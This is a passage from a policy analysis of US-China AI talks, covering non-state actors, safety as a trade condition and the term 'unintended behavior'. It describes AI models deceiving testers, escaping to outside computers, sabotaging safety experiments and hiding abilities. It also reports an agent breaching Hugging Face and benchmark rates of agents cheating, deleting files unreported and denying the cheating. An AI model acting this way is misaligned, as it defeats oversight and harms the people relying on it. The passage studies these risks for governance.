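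In the later interview with Hass, Chan specified that the guidelines would be nonbinding.

The responses raise several objections. O'Hanlon doubts that governments could check compliance, because biological laboratories and computers lack the large, distinctive sites that make nuclear arms control practicable, and suggests screening people who want advanced equipment for making DNA. Qi argues against measuring ability alone, because an AI tool for biological design is most dangerous where laboratory oversight is weak, materials cross borders easily and practical know-how circulates online. Zheng thinks an agreement between two countries would be too narrow and wants it to lead to United Nations rules.

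The collection mentions misaligned systems only in passing. O'Hanlon cites the fear of Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, that a superintelligent system could manipulate a human into making and releasing a lethal virus. An agreement on non-state actors would cover the human but not the system, which would keep running even if the police arrested the human.

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua has made the most developed Chinese case for starting with risk from third parties. In an essay in the June volume by Xiao and colleagues, Xiao singles out two dangers. The first is that AI makes sophisticated hacking easier, and when governments deeply mistrust each other, one may mistake an attack for deliberate escalation by its rival. The second is that AI may let small groups, or even individuals, do biological work that once required an advanced state laboratory. Because the first danger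 arises partly from misunderstanding between states, an agreement to keep models from criminals would help with it only indirectly, by reducing the number of attacks that governments could misread.

By September Xiao was calling misuse by non-state actors the "clearest opportunity for early cooperation". The proposals include naming types of infrastructure that deserve protection and drawing up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable hacking with AI. Xiao borrows a three-part scheme from the International AI Safety Report, a survey by more than a hundred experts led by Bengio. Misuse is the first category, and malfunctions of advanced systems fall in a separate one with its own remedies, such as testing before release and incident reports. Xiao therefore does not expect wording about non-state actors to cover misalignment as well.

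### Who counts as a non-state actor

Bessent did not define his term. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004), which obliges every country to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and traffickers, defines a non-state actor as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in activities that the resolution covers. The definition applies only for the purposes of that resolution.

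A non-state actor is a person or group acting without a state's authority, even if a state employs them. This includes a government scientist who sells a pathogen on the side, but not a private company that makes vaccines under a government licence.

Suppose a government licenses a laboratory to train frontier models, and one of the models begins to sabotage the safety experiments its developers assign to it. No non-state actor is involved. The laboratory is an entity and the researchers are individuals, but the laboratory is acting under its licence and the researchers are doing their jobs. The law treats the model as the laboratory's property, and the model is running on the laboratory's computers with the laboratory's permission.

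A lawyer could reply that no licence permits sabotage, so the model is acting without lawful authority. But a court would then have to treat software as an "entity" capable of acting for itself, and that reading might also cover ordinary faulty software, such as a spreadsheet. A laboratory without a licence may obey the law without acting under a state's authority. On a strict reading, a protocol to keep powerful models from non-state actors might therefore have to keep them from the private companies that build them. Nobody intends that, but the phrase relies heavily on readers already knowing who the dangerous actors are.

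Resolution 1540 is an encouraging precedent for agreement between rivals. An American draft circulated for months among the five permanent members of the Security Council, including China, before other countries joined the debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Security Council Resolution 1540*. Datan (2005), in *Security Council Resolution 1540*, describes how the text narrowed into a code of conduct that the five could accept and that did not rely on any definition of "terrorist". The resolution also followed a model the five had approved in 2001, when the Council required all countries to adopt counter-terrorism laws, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540 At a Glance*.

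The resolution's duties reach beyond its definition to cover people who lawfully hold dangerous materials. To prevent theft, governments must make sure these holders account for the materials, secure them and protect them physically. A similar AI agreement would give governments a reason to inspect security inside their own laboratories, and some of that security would also contain a misaligned model.

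### Treating an escaped AI as a third party

Drafters could try to fix the wording by classing an AI system that has escaped its developer and is under nobody's control as a third party hostile to both states, much like a terrorist group. American analysts have developed most of this idea. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) discusses "AI as a threat actor" in its chapter on where AI threats come from. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives a strategic reason: a superintelligent system that American developers failed to control could disempower both countries, which for China would be no better than an American victory.

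This revision keeps the best feature of Bessent's wording, which is that both governments face a common threat and neither has to admit anything. It also gives a government that learns of an escaped agent a reason to warn the other, share records of what the agent did and help cut off the computers it is using. Something like this has already happened without a treaty. During a test, an OpenAI agent reportedly got into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, and Xiao writes that an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai helped contain it.

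Describing an AI model as a hostile third party works only after people have lost control of it. Imagine that on Monday a model deceives the people testing it, and on Wednesday it copies itself to computers its developer cannot reach. By Wednesday it is a common enemy. But on Monday, when the developer can still switch it off, it is a company's most valuable product and its government probably counts it as a national asset, so no treasury secretary will call it a hostile third party. The description can therefore help to limit the damage, but it gives nobody a reason to prevent the escape.

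If an agent from an American laboratory disabled a Chinese port, Washington would say that the agent had escaped, and Beijing would have to decide whether that was true. A government could use the same explanation to disown an attack it had ordered. Developers might also like to classify escaped agents as third parties, since this would shift blame from the company that gave an agent internet access to the agent itself.

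An escaped system will not always act alone. An essay on China-US Focus describes a scenario in which fanatical groups or rogue states use misaligned agents as weapons, and the agents' unpredictability adds to the danger. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* lists threats between states, threats from non-state actors and misalignment separately because they present different challenges. For drafting, separate categories seem sounder than broadening "actor" to include machines.

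### Which precautions also work on a misaligned model

An agreement about criminals might still help against misalignment by accident, if it led laboratories to take precautions that work against both. Some do.

| Precaution | Effect on criminals | Effect on a misaligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights | Makes theft harder | Makes it harder for the model to send out a copy of itself |
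| Testing for dangerous abilities | Reveals what a criminal could do with the model | Reveals some of the harm the model could do by itself |
| Monitoring use | Catches people planning attacks | Catches agents carrying them out |
| Vetting customers | Turns away known offenders | None |
| Restricting access | Leaves fewer people able to misuse the model | Little, since the model still runs inside the laboratory |

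Anyone who copies a model's weights, its trained parameters, has the model. A limit on how much data can leave the laboratory's computers will stop both an outside thief and a model trying to copy itself. But security that watches only for outsiders will miss an insider, and a programming agent may have passwords and permissions that no outsider has. Weight protection helps against misalignment if the laboratory treats its own models as possible insider threats.

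Tests for dangerous abilities help assess both misuse by third parties and loss of control, because the ability is the same whoever uses it. If a model can break into a simulated hospital network, a criminal could tell it to attack a real one, and the model might also do so unasked. But a test shows only the minimum a model can do, because testers may fail to draw out an ability or the model may hide it. It also doesn't measure what the model is inclined to do, so a misaligned model with modest abilities would pass.

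A developer that uses monitoring to catch criminals will examine what its customers type, but may pay much less attention to what its own agents do for its staff. Chan's proposed guidelines have the same limit because they concern models that companies release. Extending the monitoring to internal deployment would be technically straightforward, but a promise about non-state actors gives no reason to do it.

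The last two rows of the table show where this wording could do harm. Vetting customers and restricting access are the precautions that follow most directly from "don't get a hold of", and they do the least to address misalignment. A government that judged its success by how few outsiders had a powerful model would give its highest rating to a laboratory that released nothing and let its models run most of its research, as in case D.

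MacCarthy and Schonander avoid this by starting with technical problems instead of actors. Their proposed exchange would include methods for keeping AI models inside safe environments, which are useful against both hackers trying to break in and AI agents trying to escape.

### Open-weight models and the American lead

Zheng recalls that nuclear non-proliferation was meant to keep weapons from terrorists and also from states that did not yet have them. China already had nuclear weapons, so the rule did not deny them to it. With AI, Chinese specialists fear that a rule presented as a safeguard against terrorists would work against China.

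The handling of Anthropic's Mythos model has given China grounds for suspicion. Anthropic shared the model with a group of organizations so they could repair their software. By July the group had 150 members in fifteen countries, none of them Chinese. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. In June the US government restricted foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a version with more safeguards. It later lifted the restriction on Fable but, as of July, allowed only approved American users to have the stronger Mythos 5. Each of these decisions is defensible as a precaution against hackers, but together they also kept the best tool for finding software flaws from Chinese banks and hospitals, which face attacks from hackers too.

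Open-weight models intensify the conflict. Any non-state actor can download one, so Bessent's sentence, taken literally, forbids releasing a powerful model with open weights. That would hurt China more than the United States. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) explains that open release keeps Chinese laboratories close to the frontier despite their shortage of computing power, because wide use leads to improvements, which lead to wider use. By then, developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. Cai Cuihong of Fudan warned on the day of Bessent's interview that AI security must not become an "all-purpose justification" for treating open-source models and scientific exchange as security threats. In the Brookings–Tsinghua collection, Qi opposes broad limits on the spread of AI abilities, and Zheng opposes "comprehensive technology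 denial".

Once an open model has been downloaded, its developer can't vet users or monitor what they do with it, and users can strip out its safeguards. That leaves testing and training before release. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), written before the May summit, cites an evaluation in which the Chinese open model Kimi K2.5 was less reliable than American models at refusing requests to make bioweapons. A gang could use such a model in China as easily as in the United States, so Beijing has its own reasons to care.

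The administration's AI Action Plan encourages American open models, so Washington does not object to openness as such. MacCarthy and Schonander want the two countries to treat the security of open models as a shared, unsolved technical problem, without pressing China to stop releasing them. A joint text could borrow from the preamble to Resolution 1540, which affirms that preventing proliferation should not hamper international cooperation for peaceful purposes. Before the September summit, Bessent said he expected the talks to cover "both open and closed weight models", according to Curi and Caputo (2026) in *Scoop*.

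The Chinese objection is stronger against limits on who may have a model than against tests before its release. Limits on access also become less effective over time. *Model Panic*, from the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favors free markets, questions whether closing off one provider controls an ability at all or only decides who can use it conveniently. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, an open-weight model Moonshot released in July, overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 on a prominent programming leaderboard within a day. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* later suggested that a Chinese model as capable as Mythos might arrive soon. If a Chinese laboratory publishes such a model, an American list of approved users will not keep its abilities from criminals.

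Beijing has not settled its own position. In a speech the day after Moonshot's release, Xi urged countries to encourage open source and also called for monitoring and early-warning systems. Tech Policy Press' *Will China crack down on open weight models* describes this as an unresolved tension, not an unconditional endorsement of open models. Chinese companies may also keep some of their best models closed, as The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* predicts, which would ease the dispute without either side having to concede. But neither the objection nor the reply addresses the problem open release poses for misalignment. If a flaw appears only after thousands of people have downloaded a model, nobody can switch off all the copies.

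### The five cases

If the two governments signed Bessent's sentence as he spoke it, it would fully cover case A, in which criminals have obtained a frontier model. Each government would have reason to warn the other, tighten security at its laboratories and restrict what the criminals could reach.

The wording does not cover case B, in which an agent attacks outside systems without being told to, because no outsider has obtained the model. The victim's government might invoke the agreement for the first few hours, while it still suspected a gang, and then lose its reason to do so when it learned that no outsider was behind the attack. Adding escaped AI systems to the wording as a third party would cover case B.

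Neither version covers case C, where a released model changes its behavior while lawful customers continue to use it. In case D, the flawed models have not left the laboratory, so none has been stolen or has escaped. A government might still demand better protection for their weights, but that would leave the flaw in place.

The plain wording about loss of control covered cases B, C and D, none of which Bessent's sentence covers. A text that contained both phrases would cover four of the five cases and be as politically difficult as the more difficult phrase. It would still leave out case E, in which an officer approves recommendations he cannot check. The officer acts under the lawful authority of a state, so he falls outside the definition of a non-state actor.

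## Safety as a condition for adoption and trade

Bessent's sentence about non-state actors treats a powerful model as something to keep out of their hands, but most of what the two governments publish about AI treats it as a product that they want factories, hospitals and foreign customers to use more. Both governments can therefore also describe risk as an obstacle to adoption and trade, because people will not buy or rely on AI they think is unsafe, and governments will not let it across their borders. This lets officials ask for safety as a way to support growth, without asking anyone to slow down.

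Nobody has published a draft of such a text. A sentence that both governments could sign might read: "AI should be safe, so that people and businesses can adopt and trade it with confidence." Signing it would carry very little political risk, because it doesn't criticize any company or mention catastrophe. Trump could present it as help for American exports, and Xi could present it as support for development. But "safe" here means safe enough to satisfy buyers, who can't judge risks they can't see.

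### "Check brakes before setting off"

On the eve of Trump's visit to Beijing in May, China's ambassador to the United States, Xie Feng, gave an interview to *Newsweek*. According to a paraphrase by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026), Xie called competition in AI "only natural" and said the two countries should race to the top, put equal emphasis on development and security, and check brakes before setting off. The brake comparison is a good one for an audience that dislikes regulation, since people check their brakes because they intend to drive. *China-US launch AI dialogue* took the remark as a hint that Beijing would discuss more than Bessent's topic of non-state actors.

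Xie also used the interview to ask Washington to remove its tariffs and other restrictions "completely". He made a similar link between safety and trade in June, at a dinner of American companies that trade with China. He told them that AI must develop in an orderly way and not grow wild, and that business should help to open the barriers between the two countries' technologies, markets and industries, according to TMTPost's *中国驻美大使：让人工智能成为中美合作的新疆域、人类创新发展的新阶梯* (2026). *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI* (2026) quotes him going a little further after the September summit, saying that the two countries need to "jointly install guardrails and brakes". Building safeguards jointly would require each country to accept some of the other's engineering, which checking its own systems would not.

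Chinese official documents also pair development with security. In his Shanghai speech in July 2026, Xi put openness and innovation first among four points and "security and controllability" second, as Tech Policy Press noted. The Foreign Ministry's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) pairs the two most fully. The first of its thirteen articles calls for the worldwide adoption of AI, and later ones for its use in manufacturing, health care, education and farming. Under the article on public services, governments should favor "reliable" AI and regularly assess its safety. Another article calls for risk testing, different rules for different levels of risk, and emergency plans.

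The plan's twelfth article recommends "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment". Under mutual recognition, a long-standing tool of trade policy, two countries accept each other's tests, so a kettle certified in one can be sold in the other without a second inspection. The plan lists these platforms, joint laboratories and events that match AI suppliers with customers as help for developing countries. Safety testing is therefore partly a way to open markets. The plan also recommends more interpretable systems, which would help against misalignment, but it does not mention systems that pursue aims of their own.

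In July 2026, China's economic planning agency and other departments issued a further plan that leans even more toward use. China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) summarizes the plan's measures on data, computing power, open-source development, applications and training, and mentions safety only in the hope for an open-source ecosystem that is "open, inclusive, secure, and well-governed". Explaining why adoption matters so much to Beijing, Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, said that China's advantage was never the largest model but its many factories and "cost-conscious business owners" (Asia Times, 2026). Such owners will probably pay for little safety beyond what keeps their production lines running.

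### "Best and safest" in Washington

The American version of the argument goes back at least to the AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan blamed slow adoption, especially in fields such as health care, partly on distrust of the technology and on a lack of clear standards for managing its risks. That month Trump also ordered a program to export American AI in complete packages, which range from chips to applications and include measures to secure the models.

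In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on AI innovation and security. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the administration's one goal is to ensure that "the best and safest tech is deployed rapidly". The order has three main instruments: a classified benchmark of how well a model can hack, a voluntary framework that gives the government early access to covered models, and help for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities that need AI security tools. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licenses for developing or releasing models.

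"Safest" in this order is therefore largely about hacking. The benchmark usefully measures what a model can do to a computer network when someone asks, but not what it might do unasked.

Bessent has tried to hold the same balance in public. In May he said the government had to find the combination that would give the most innovation and the most safety, as Lawder reported. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). By October he was criticizing AI "alarmism" while conceding that "safe" development and more cooperation with China were desirable (International Business Times, 2026, *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns*). These statements are consistent as long as safety helps a product to sell, but they would start to conflict if safety ever meant keeping a product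 off the market.

### Do buyers turn unsafe AI away?

In *Shared safety responsibility* (Cai, 2026), an essay published during the May summit, Cai Cuihong argues that without a basic framework of trust, trade in AI-enabled products could be "consumed by security concerns". This has partly happened. Washington has required Nvidia's H200 chips to pass through the United States for testing on their way to China, and Fudan University reports that the requirement heightened Chinese fears of tampering and hidden backdoors. Washington had approved about ten Chinese companies as buyers, but by late May Nvidia had not delivered any of the chips. By July, according to Quartz (2026), the American government was considering limits on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, and Chinese authorities were discussing limits on foreign access to China's best models.

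In each of these cases, though, one government was mainly worried about the other, and nobody refused H200 chips out of concern that an AI system might develop aims of its own.

Ordinary customers have been much less particular about security. Chinese models handled 1 percent of the world's AI workloads in late 2024 and 30 percent by the end of 2025, according to *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (Fedasiuk, 2026). Warnings about the models' security did not prevent that growth. In Global Times' *AI development calls for 'AI+ security'*, a Chinese political adviser and cybersecurity expert called security the "bottom-line requirement" for lasting innovation, but complained that most institutions deployed large models rather casually and were unaware of the risks. If that is right, careless sellers will not lose business until something goes visibly wrong.

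Banks and hospitals may be stricter about safety than the programmers who adopted these models first, and one bad accident could make all customers stricter. But even strict customers can act only on failures that someone has noticed.

### Two safety measures at the same price

A calculation with invented numbers shows when the argument works and fails. Suppose a company sells a model to hospitals and can choose between two safety measures that cost $50 million each.

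The first is a set of checks that catches wrong drug doses. An error that customers notice would cost the company $1 billion in compensation and lost contracts, and the checks cut the chance of one from 10% to 2%. Spending $50 million on them therefore lowers the company's expected loss by $80 million, from $100 million to $20 million. The company would buy the checks without any encouragement from Washington or Beijing.

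The second measure is research into whether the model has hidden aims that could lead it to sabotage the systems it runs. The research would cut the chance of such a disaster from 0.02% to 0.01%. The disaster would cost the company $100 billion, which is everything it has, and the world $1 trillion, including the company's loss.

| | Company | World |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the hidden failure happens | $100 billion | $1 trillion |
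| Cut in the chance of failure | 0.01 percentage points | 0.01 percentage points |
| Expected saving | $10 million | $100 million |
| Cost of the research | $50 million | $50 million |

The research would return twice its cost to the world but only a fifth of its cost to the company, so the company does not pay for it.

Part of the trouble is that a company cannot lose more than it owns, so the other $900 billion falls on everybody else, as the cost of pollution does. Customers would bear some of that loss and might gladly pay more for a less risky model. But they can't tell which companies did the research, so a careful company cannot charge more.

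At these prices, the company would pay for any measure that cut the risk by more than 0.05 percentage points, while the world would want any measure that cut it by more than 0.005 points. The company would turn down only those measures the world wants that fall between the two figures. If it put the chance of disaster at 2% and thought the research would halve it, it would expect to save $1 billion and would fund the research immediately. Sellers therefore have their own reasons to worry about misalignment, if they believe the danger is large. But nobody can measure a hidden risk of this kind to two decimal places, and a company in a race has an obvious motive to believe the lower figure.

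Misalignment can also start as a visible failure and become a hidden one. Customers will complain about the programming agent that rewrote its tests, and the developer will train the next version until the complaints stop. That training may remove the bad aim, or it may remove only the habits that customers could notice. Sales would go up either way. A government that relied on customers to demand safety would be relying on people who cannot tell these two outcomes apart.

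### AI talks beside tariffs

The language of adoption and trade also suited the officials conducting the talks. In May, Bessent was both the chief US economic negotiator and the US representative for the AI dialogue. The Fudan analysts attribute this partly to staffing. David Sacks, the White House's AI "czar", had moved to an advisory role in March, and the two countries' trade teams were already discussing AI before the summit. By September, the administration was considering Bessent for the czar's job too, according to *Bessent eyed for Trump’s ‘AI czar’* (Gold and Talcott, 2026).

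Bessent's counterpart is Vice Premier He Lifeng, and the two do not usually discuss AI. In a July video call with US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer, they discussed rare earths, American farm products and two new boards for trade and investment, according to Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026). On 20 September they met at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan, along with Greer and the Chinese trade negotiator Li Chenggang. That weekend's talks included the American proposal for incident alerts and put the Board of Trade into operation. The board is to settle tariff cuts on $30 billion of non-sensitive goods in each direction, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

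Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) placed the AI exchange within "consultations on economic and trade issues". Sedensky's *Bessent* (2026) quoted Bessent telling reporters that AI, "just like any cross-border activity", called for more transparency between the two leading powers. Finance ministries have long experience with other cross-border activities, such as shipping and banking.

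The advantage of discussing AI in trade talks is that tariffs and minerals keep bringing negotiators back, whereas the AI specialists who met in Geneva in 2024 never held a second round. The drawback is that progress on AI then depends on the rest of the negotiations. Stanciuc points out that the tariff truce and China's suspension of its rare-earth export controls were both due to end on 10 November. In September, the negotiators therefore had a deadline seven weeks away that had nothing to do with AI safety, and either side could have withheld cooperation on AI to gain something on minerals.

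Chip export controls, the trade issue that matters most to AI, stayed out of the talks. Greer said in May that the delegations "did not talk about chip export controls", according to Bloomberg Government's *Greer* (2026), and he excluded them again in September. Trump said after the May summit that the subject had not come up, and then that it had. Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026) suggests that the omission mattered little to Beijing, because China now wants to rely on its own chips and has been restricting imports of American ones. But just before that summit, China's foreign ministry had accused Washington of "overstretching of national security" over a bill to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, according to The Next Web's *Chip export controls were not a major topic in Beijing*. Both reports can be true, because a country that wants to make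 its own chips can do without Nvidia's more easily than it can do without the equipment to make them.

Leaving chips out makes the talks easier but the wording less believable. The United States withholds its best chips because they work so well, not because they are unsafe. A Chinese official who signed a sentence about trading safe AI across borders with confidence could fairly ask why it did not apply to chips.

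### What finance officials can deliver

Finance officials can do a good deal about failures that cost money. They can press banks to repair their software, as the Treasury did after Anthropic announced Mythos, and they can offer tariff cuts in exchange for concessions. They are also better prepared than most officials to understand the hidden failure in the calculation above. A bank's collapse can cost a country far more than the bank's owners lose, which is a large part of why governments make banks hold capital.

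But much of what an AI agreement would need belongs to other departments. When Bessent was asked in November about delays in restricting technology exports to a company called Megaspeed, he answered, "Commerce has the pen" (Lotz, 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*). EconoTimes' *Bessent challenges Lutnick over delays in Mega Speed export curbs* (2026) describes the exchange as a challenge to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick amid divisions over China policy. The Commerce Department also houses the government's center for AI standards and testing, so if Bessent promises Beijing an exchange of test methods, Lutnick's staff will have to provide much of what the United States shares.

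The Treasury also has no authority over the armed forces, although Bessent announced the leaders' understanding on military AI, as AsiaOne reported. He Lifeng has a similar problem because the committee that wrote China's AI Safety Governance Framework answers to the internet regulator, not to the trade negotiators. The June order does not authorize compulsory licensing, so an American promise to keep unsafe models off the market would depend on the companies' consent or a new law.

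### Models that nobody sells

In November, Bessent spoke of testing advanced models "before their release", The Straits Times reported. That wording follows from treating AI as merchandise, because customers first get access to a model at release. It leaves out internal deployment, when a developer uses a model that has not been sold or exported. This period may last for months, and the model may never go on sale.

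An AI laboratory is a customer for its own models and has reason to catch visible flaws, since a model that spoils experiments wastes the laboratory's money and its successors will eventually go on sale. But a model may do excellent research while passing a hidden flaw to the next version, and the tests before release will then examine a product several generations removed from the original mistake. Competition makes this worse, because a company that immediately uses its best model for research may pull ahead of one that checks it first.

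Xie's image of a driver checking the brakes before a journey has the same limit, because a laboratory whose models design their successors has already used those models extensively before it releases anything. Changing "before their release" to "before their use, including by the developer" would fix the sentence. But it would also turn a remark about products into a demand about what companies do in private, and the sentence would lose most of what makes it politically easy to accept.

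### Cai Cuihong's warning

Cai supports guardrails and lists loss of control in autonomous systems among the subjects the two countries can discuss. She also recognizes that a product safety rule could become a trade barrier. She writes that safety evaluation must not be a "pretext for intrusive audits" of a model's weights, training data or core engineering parameters, and that China will not accept one country's unilateral test results as an international standard. Xiao Qian, in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, adds that if governments treat too much of AI as a security matter, technology may split into rival blocs, raising costs for everyone and slowing innovation.

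The H200 dispute shows that the worry is reasonable. An American official could call the testing of those chips a normal precaution, while a Chinese buyer could see it as a chance to tamper with them. Neither can prove the other wrong if only one side runs the tests.

Cai's answer is to share evaluation methods. China can support interoperable evaluation formats, common terms for risks and exchanges on how to test, and the 2025 action plan would have the international standards bodies do more of this work. Suppose both countries use the same test to measure how often a medical model recommends a dangerous dose. If Washington bars a Chinese model for failing, Chinese engineers can repeat the test. This would make it much harder for a government to use a false result as an excuse to protect its own industry. The government could still ban the model on other grounds, such as where it sends patients'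 data.

Shared methods work less well for misalignment. Anyone with access to a model can count the wrong doses it gives, but searching for hidden aims may require its weights and a record of its training, which Cai wants to protect from intrusive audits. Each country could instead have its own experts examine its own models by an agreed method and tell the other what they found. That would respect her limits, but the foreign government would have to trust the findings, and the common tests were supposed to remove the need for such trust.

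### How the sentence does on the five cases

Read plainly, a promise to make AI safe for adoption and trade covers cases B and C.

Case C, the model that changes after release, is the kind of problem product-safety officials already handle. The product no longer behaves as it did in the tests, so a government has reason to warn customers, test it again and stop further sales. Chinese writers would probably agree, since both Cai and the Fudan analysts say many risks appear only after wide deployment. But officials can act only after somebody notices the change.

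In case B, the agent that attacked outside systems was still being tested, so an official would have reason to examine it and delay its sale. The sentence gives the official much less reason to warn the victim's government, because the victim was not a customer. If the laboratory announced that it had never meant to sell the agent, the official would lose even the reason to examine it.

Case A falls outside the sentence because the criminals bought nothing and the model they stole did what they told it to do. An official might argue that attacks on hospitals slow adoption by making people afraid of AI, but that argument would cover almost any bad news about AI. Case D also falls outside it because the flawed models never reach a market. Case E is a little closer, since an army that installs a decision system has adopted it, and a careful buyer would ask whether officers can check its recommendations.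 But few officials would look for rules about weapons in a sentence about trade.

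## "Unintended behavior" and other narrow technical terms

Before the May summit, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials in both capitals were considering AI talks that might cover three subjects: unexpected behavior by advanced models, autonomous military systems, and misuse of powerful open-source tools by non-state actors. The first can arise whether or not anyone sells the model. Liao Min, a Chinese vice finance minister, had joined the discussions about setting up the talks, according to Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders’ summit*. After the summit, The Wire China cautioned that the list had no official confirmation. Bessent then spoke publicly mainly about non-state actors, and unexpected behavior, the subject closest to misalignment, dropped out of public view.

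"Unintended behavior" means conduct of an AI system that nobody asked for, described without saying why it happened. It is better wording for an agreement than "unexpected behavior", because it depends on what people wanted rather than what they predicted. Once a developer has measured that its agent cheats on eight tasks in a hundred, the next case of cheating is hardly unexpected, though the developer still doesn't want it. An agreement about unexpected behavior would therefore cover less and less as testing improved. A natural Chinese translation of "unintended behavior", 非预期行为, blurs the difference because 预期 means "expectation", so drafters would have to say which they meant.

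### What the engineers would discuss

MacCarthy and Schonander made the fullest case for this kind of vocabulary in their July commentary, where they proposed reliability failures as one of the first subjects for a technical exchange. They think the next phase of talks cannot deliver the crisis mechanism that the industry analyst Paul Triolo had suggested, with red lines on hacking, military escalation and stolen models.

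Their model is what Matt Sheehan calls "parallel" action, in which each government takes precautions it thinks wise without waiting for the other to promise the same. They cite the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as a precedent. In their account, the two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement, because each had already decided to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches.

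China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Sheehan, at a Brookings event in October, proposed exchanges on how to evaluate loss-of-control risks, how to test systems that may act differently once they recognize a test, and how to build sandboxes, or closed test environments, that actually contain a model. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, said at the same event that arms control was the wrong framework for now because the data needed for such negotiations was lacking. He thought standards and guidelines were a more realistic subject.

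Technical terms such as "unintended behavior" let an engineer in Hangzhou and one in San Francisco discuss why an agent deleted the wrong files without first agreeing on whether AI threatens humanity. Neither has to accuse anyone, since even careful companies release software that does things they didn't want. For Washington, the phrase implies no new regulation, and the US standards agency NIST already writes about models that converge on "unintended solutions" during training. For Beijing, it avoids the talk of superintelligence that Chinese officials dislike and does not single out open-weight models.

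"Reliability failure" is one of the worse technical terms because it suggests a system that is not good enough at its job. That describes a hospital model that misreads a dose, but not an agent that breaks into another company's server to find the answer to its task, since making that agent more reliable might only make the break-in succeed more often.

### Counting how often agents cheat

Reward hacking is the easiest kind of unintended behavior to count. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a grader scores the result, and training strengthens whatever led to a high score, even if it was a trick rather than honest work. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for this problem, defines reward hacking as optimizing a reward signal "at the expense of the designer’s intent".

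In December 2026 the American testing company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models, each tested on 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* shows that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives other results, including 4.1% for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, between 16.6% and 44.1% for four open-weight models, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The margins of error are wide enough that small differences in rank mean little (the true rate for Opus 5.5 could plausibly be from 1.2% to 7.8%), but they don't explain a gap as large as that between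 4% and 60%.

Numbers like these give two delegations something to discuss, but they also bring back the blame that the phrase "unintended behavior" avoids. The Ukrainian outlet InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reported that models from the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst cheaters, along with one from the American chipmaker Nvidia. Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial website, gave the rates for Grok and Gemini but not for the Chinese models, although it did report a poor result for Moonshot on a different test. Chinese engineers clearly have words for the problem, since the report translated reward hacking as 奖励劫持, "reward hijacking", and described the more serious misalignment that can follow as 目标错位, roughly "misplaced goals".

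The comparison does not always favor American models. In an earlier check, NIST looked for agents that had solved any of 40 hacking exercises by finding the answers online. It found three cases for OpenAI's GPT-5 and one for OpenAI's o3, but none for the DeepSeek and Alibaba models it tested. A Chinese negotiator would rather discuss that result than Gray Swan's. But Americans ran both tests, and Cai Cuihong has said that China will not treat one country's test results as an international standard.

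Cheating rates also depend on what the tester forbids. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on tests of five OpenAI and Anthropic models on hacking tasks. It counted any attempt to go beyond the task's scope or break the test's rules as cheating, and found rates from 7.8% to 14.1%, according to the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. These rates are not comparable to Gray Swan's because the tasks and rules were different. American and Chinese engineers would first have to agree on a list of forbidden shortcuts. Each country could then run the same scenarios on its own models and send the other the totals without handing over a model.

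### Unintended by whom?

"Unintended" doesn't specify whose intention counts. MacCarthy and Schonander at one point choose the user's, when they hope that models will "do what their users intend them to do". By that standard, a chatbot works correctly when it writes fraudulent letters for a swindler and malfunctions when it refuses, although its developers want it to refuse.

If the developer's intention counts instead, the swindler's letters are unintended behavior, and so is every other misuse the developer tried to prevent. The phrase would cover far more than engineers usually mean by it. If the state's intention counts, a Chinese regulator could send Washington a report about a chatbot's frank answer to a political question, because China's AI rules treat some political text as a hazard.

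A joint text could avoid most of this by covering only behavior that neither the user nor the developer asked for. That would exclude the swindler's letters, which he asked for, the refusal, which the developer wanted, and the political answer, which the user requested. It would also exclude a backdoor that a developer had installed on purpose. Governments will want to know about such backdoors too, but they are a matter for counterintelligence officers, and raising them would quickly end a friendly exchange between engineers.

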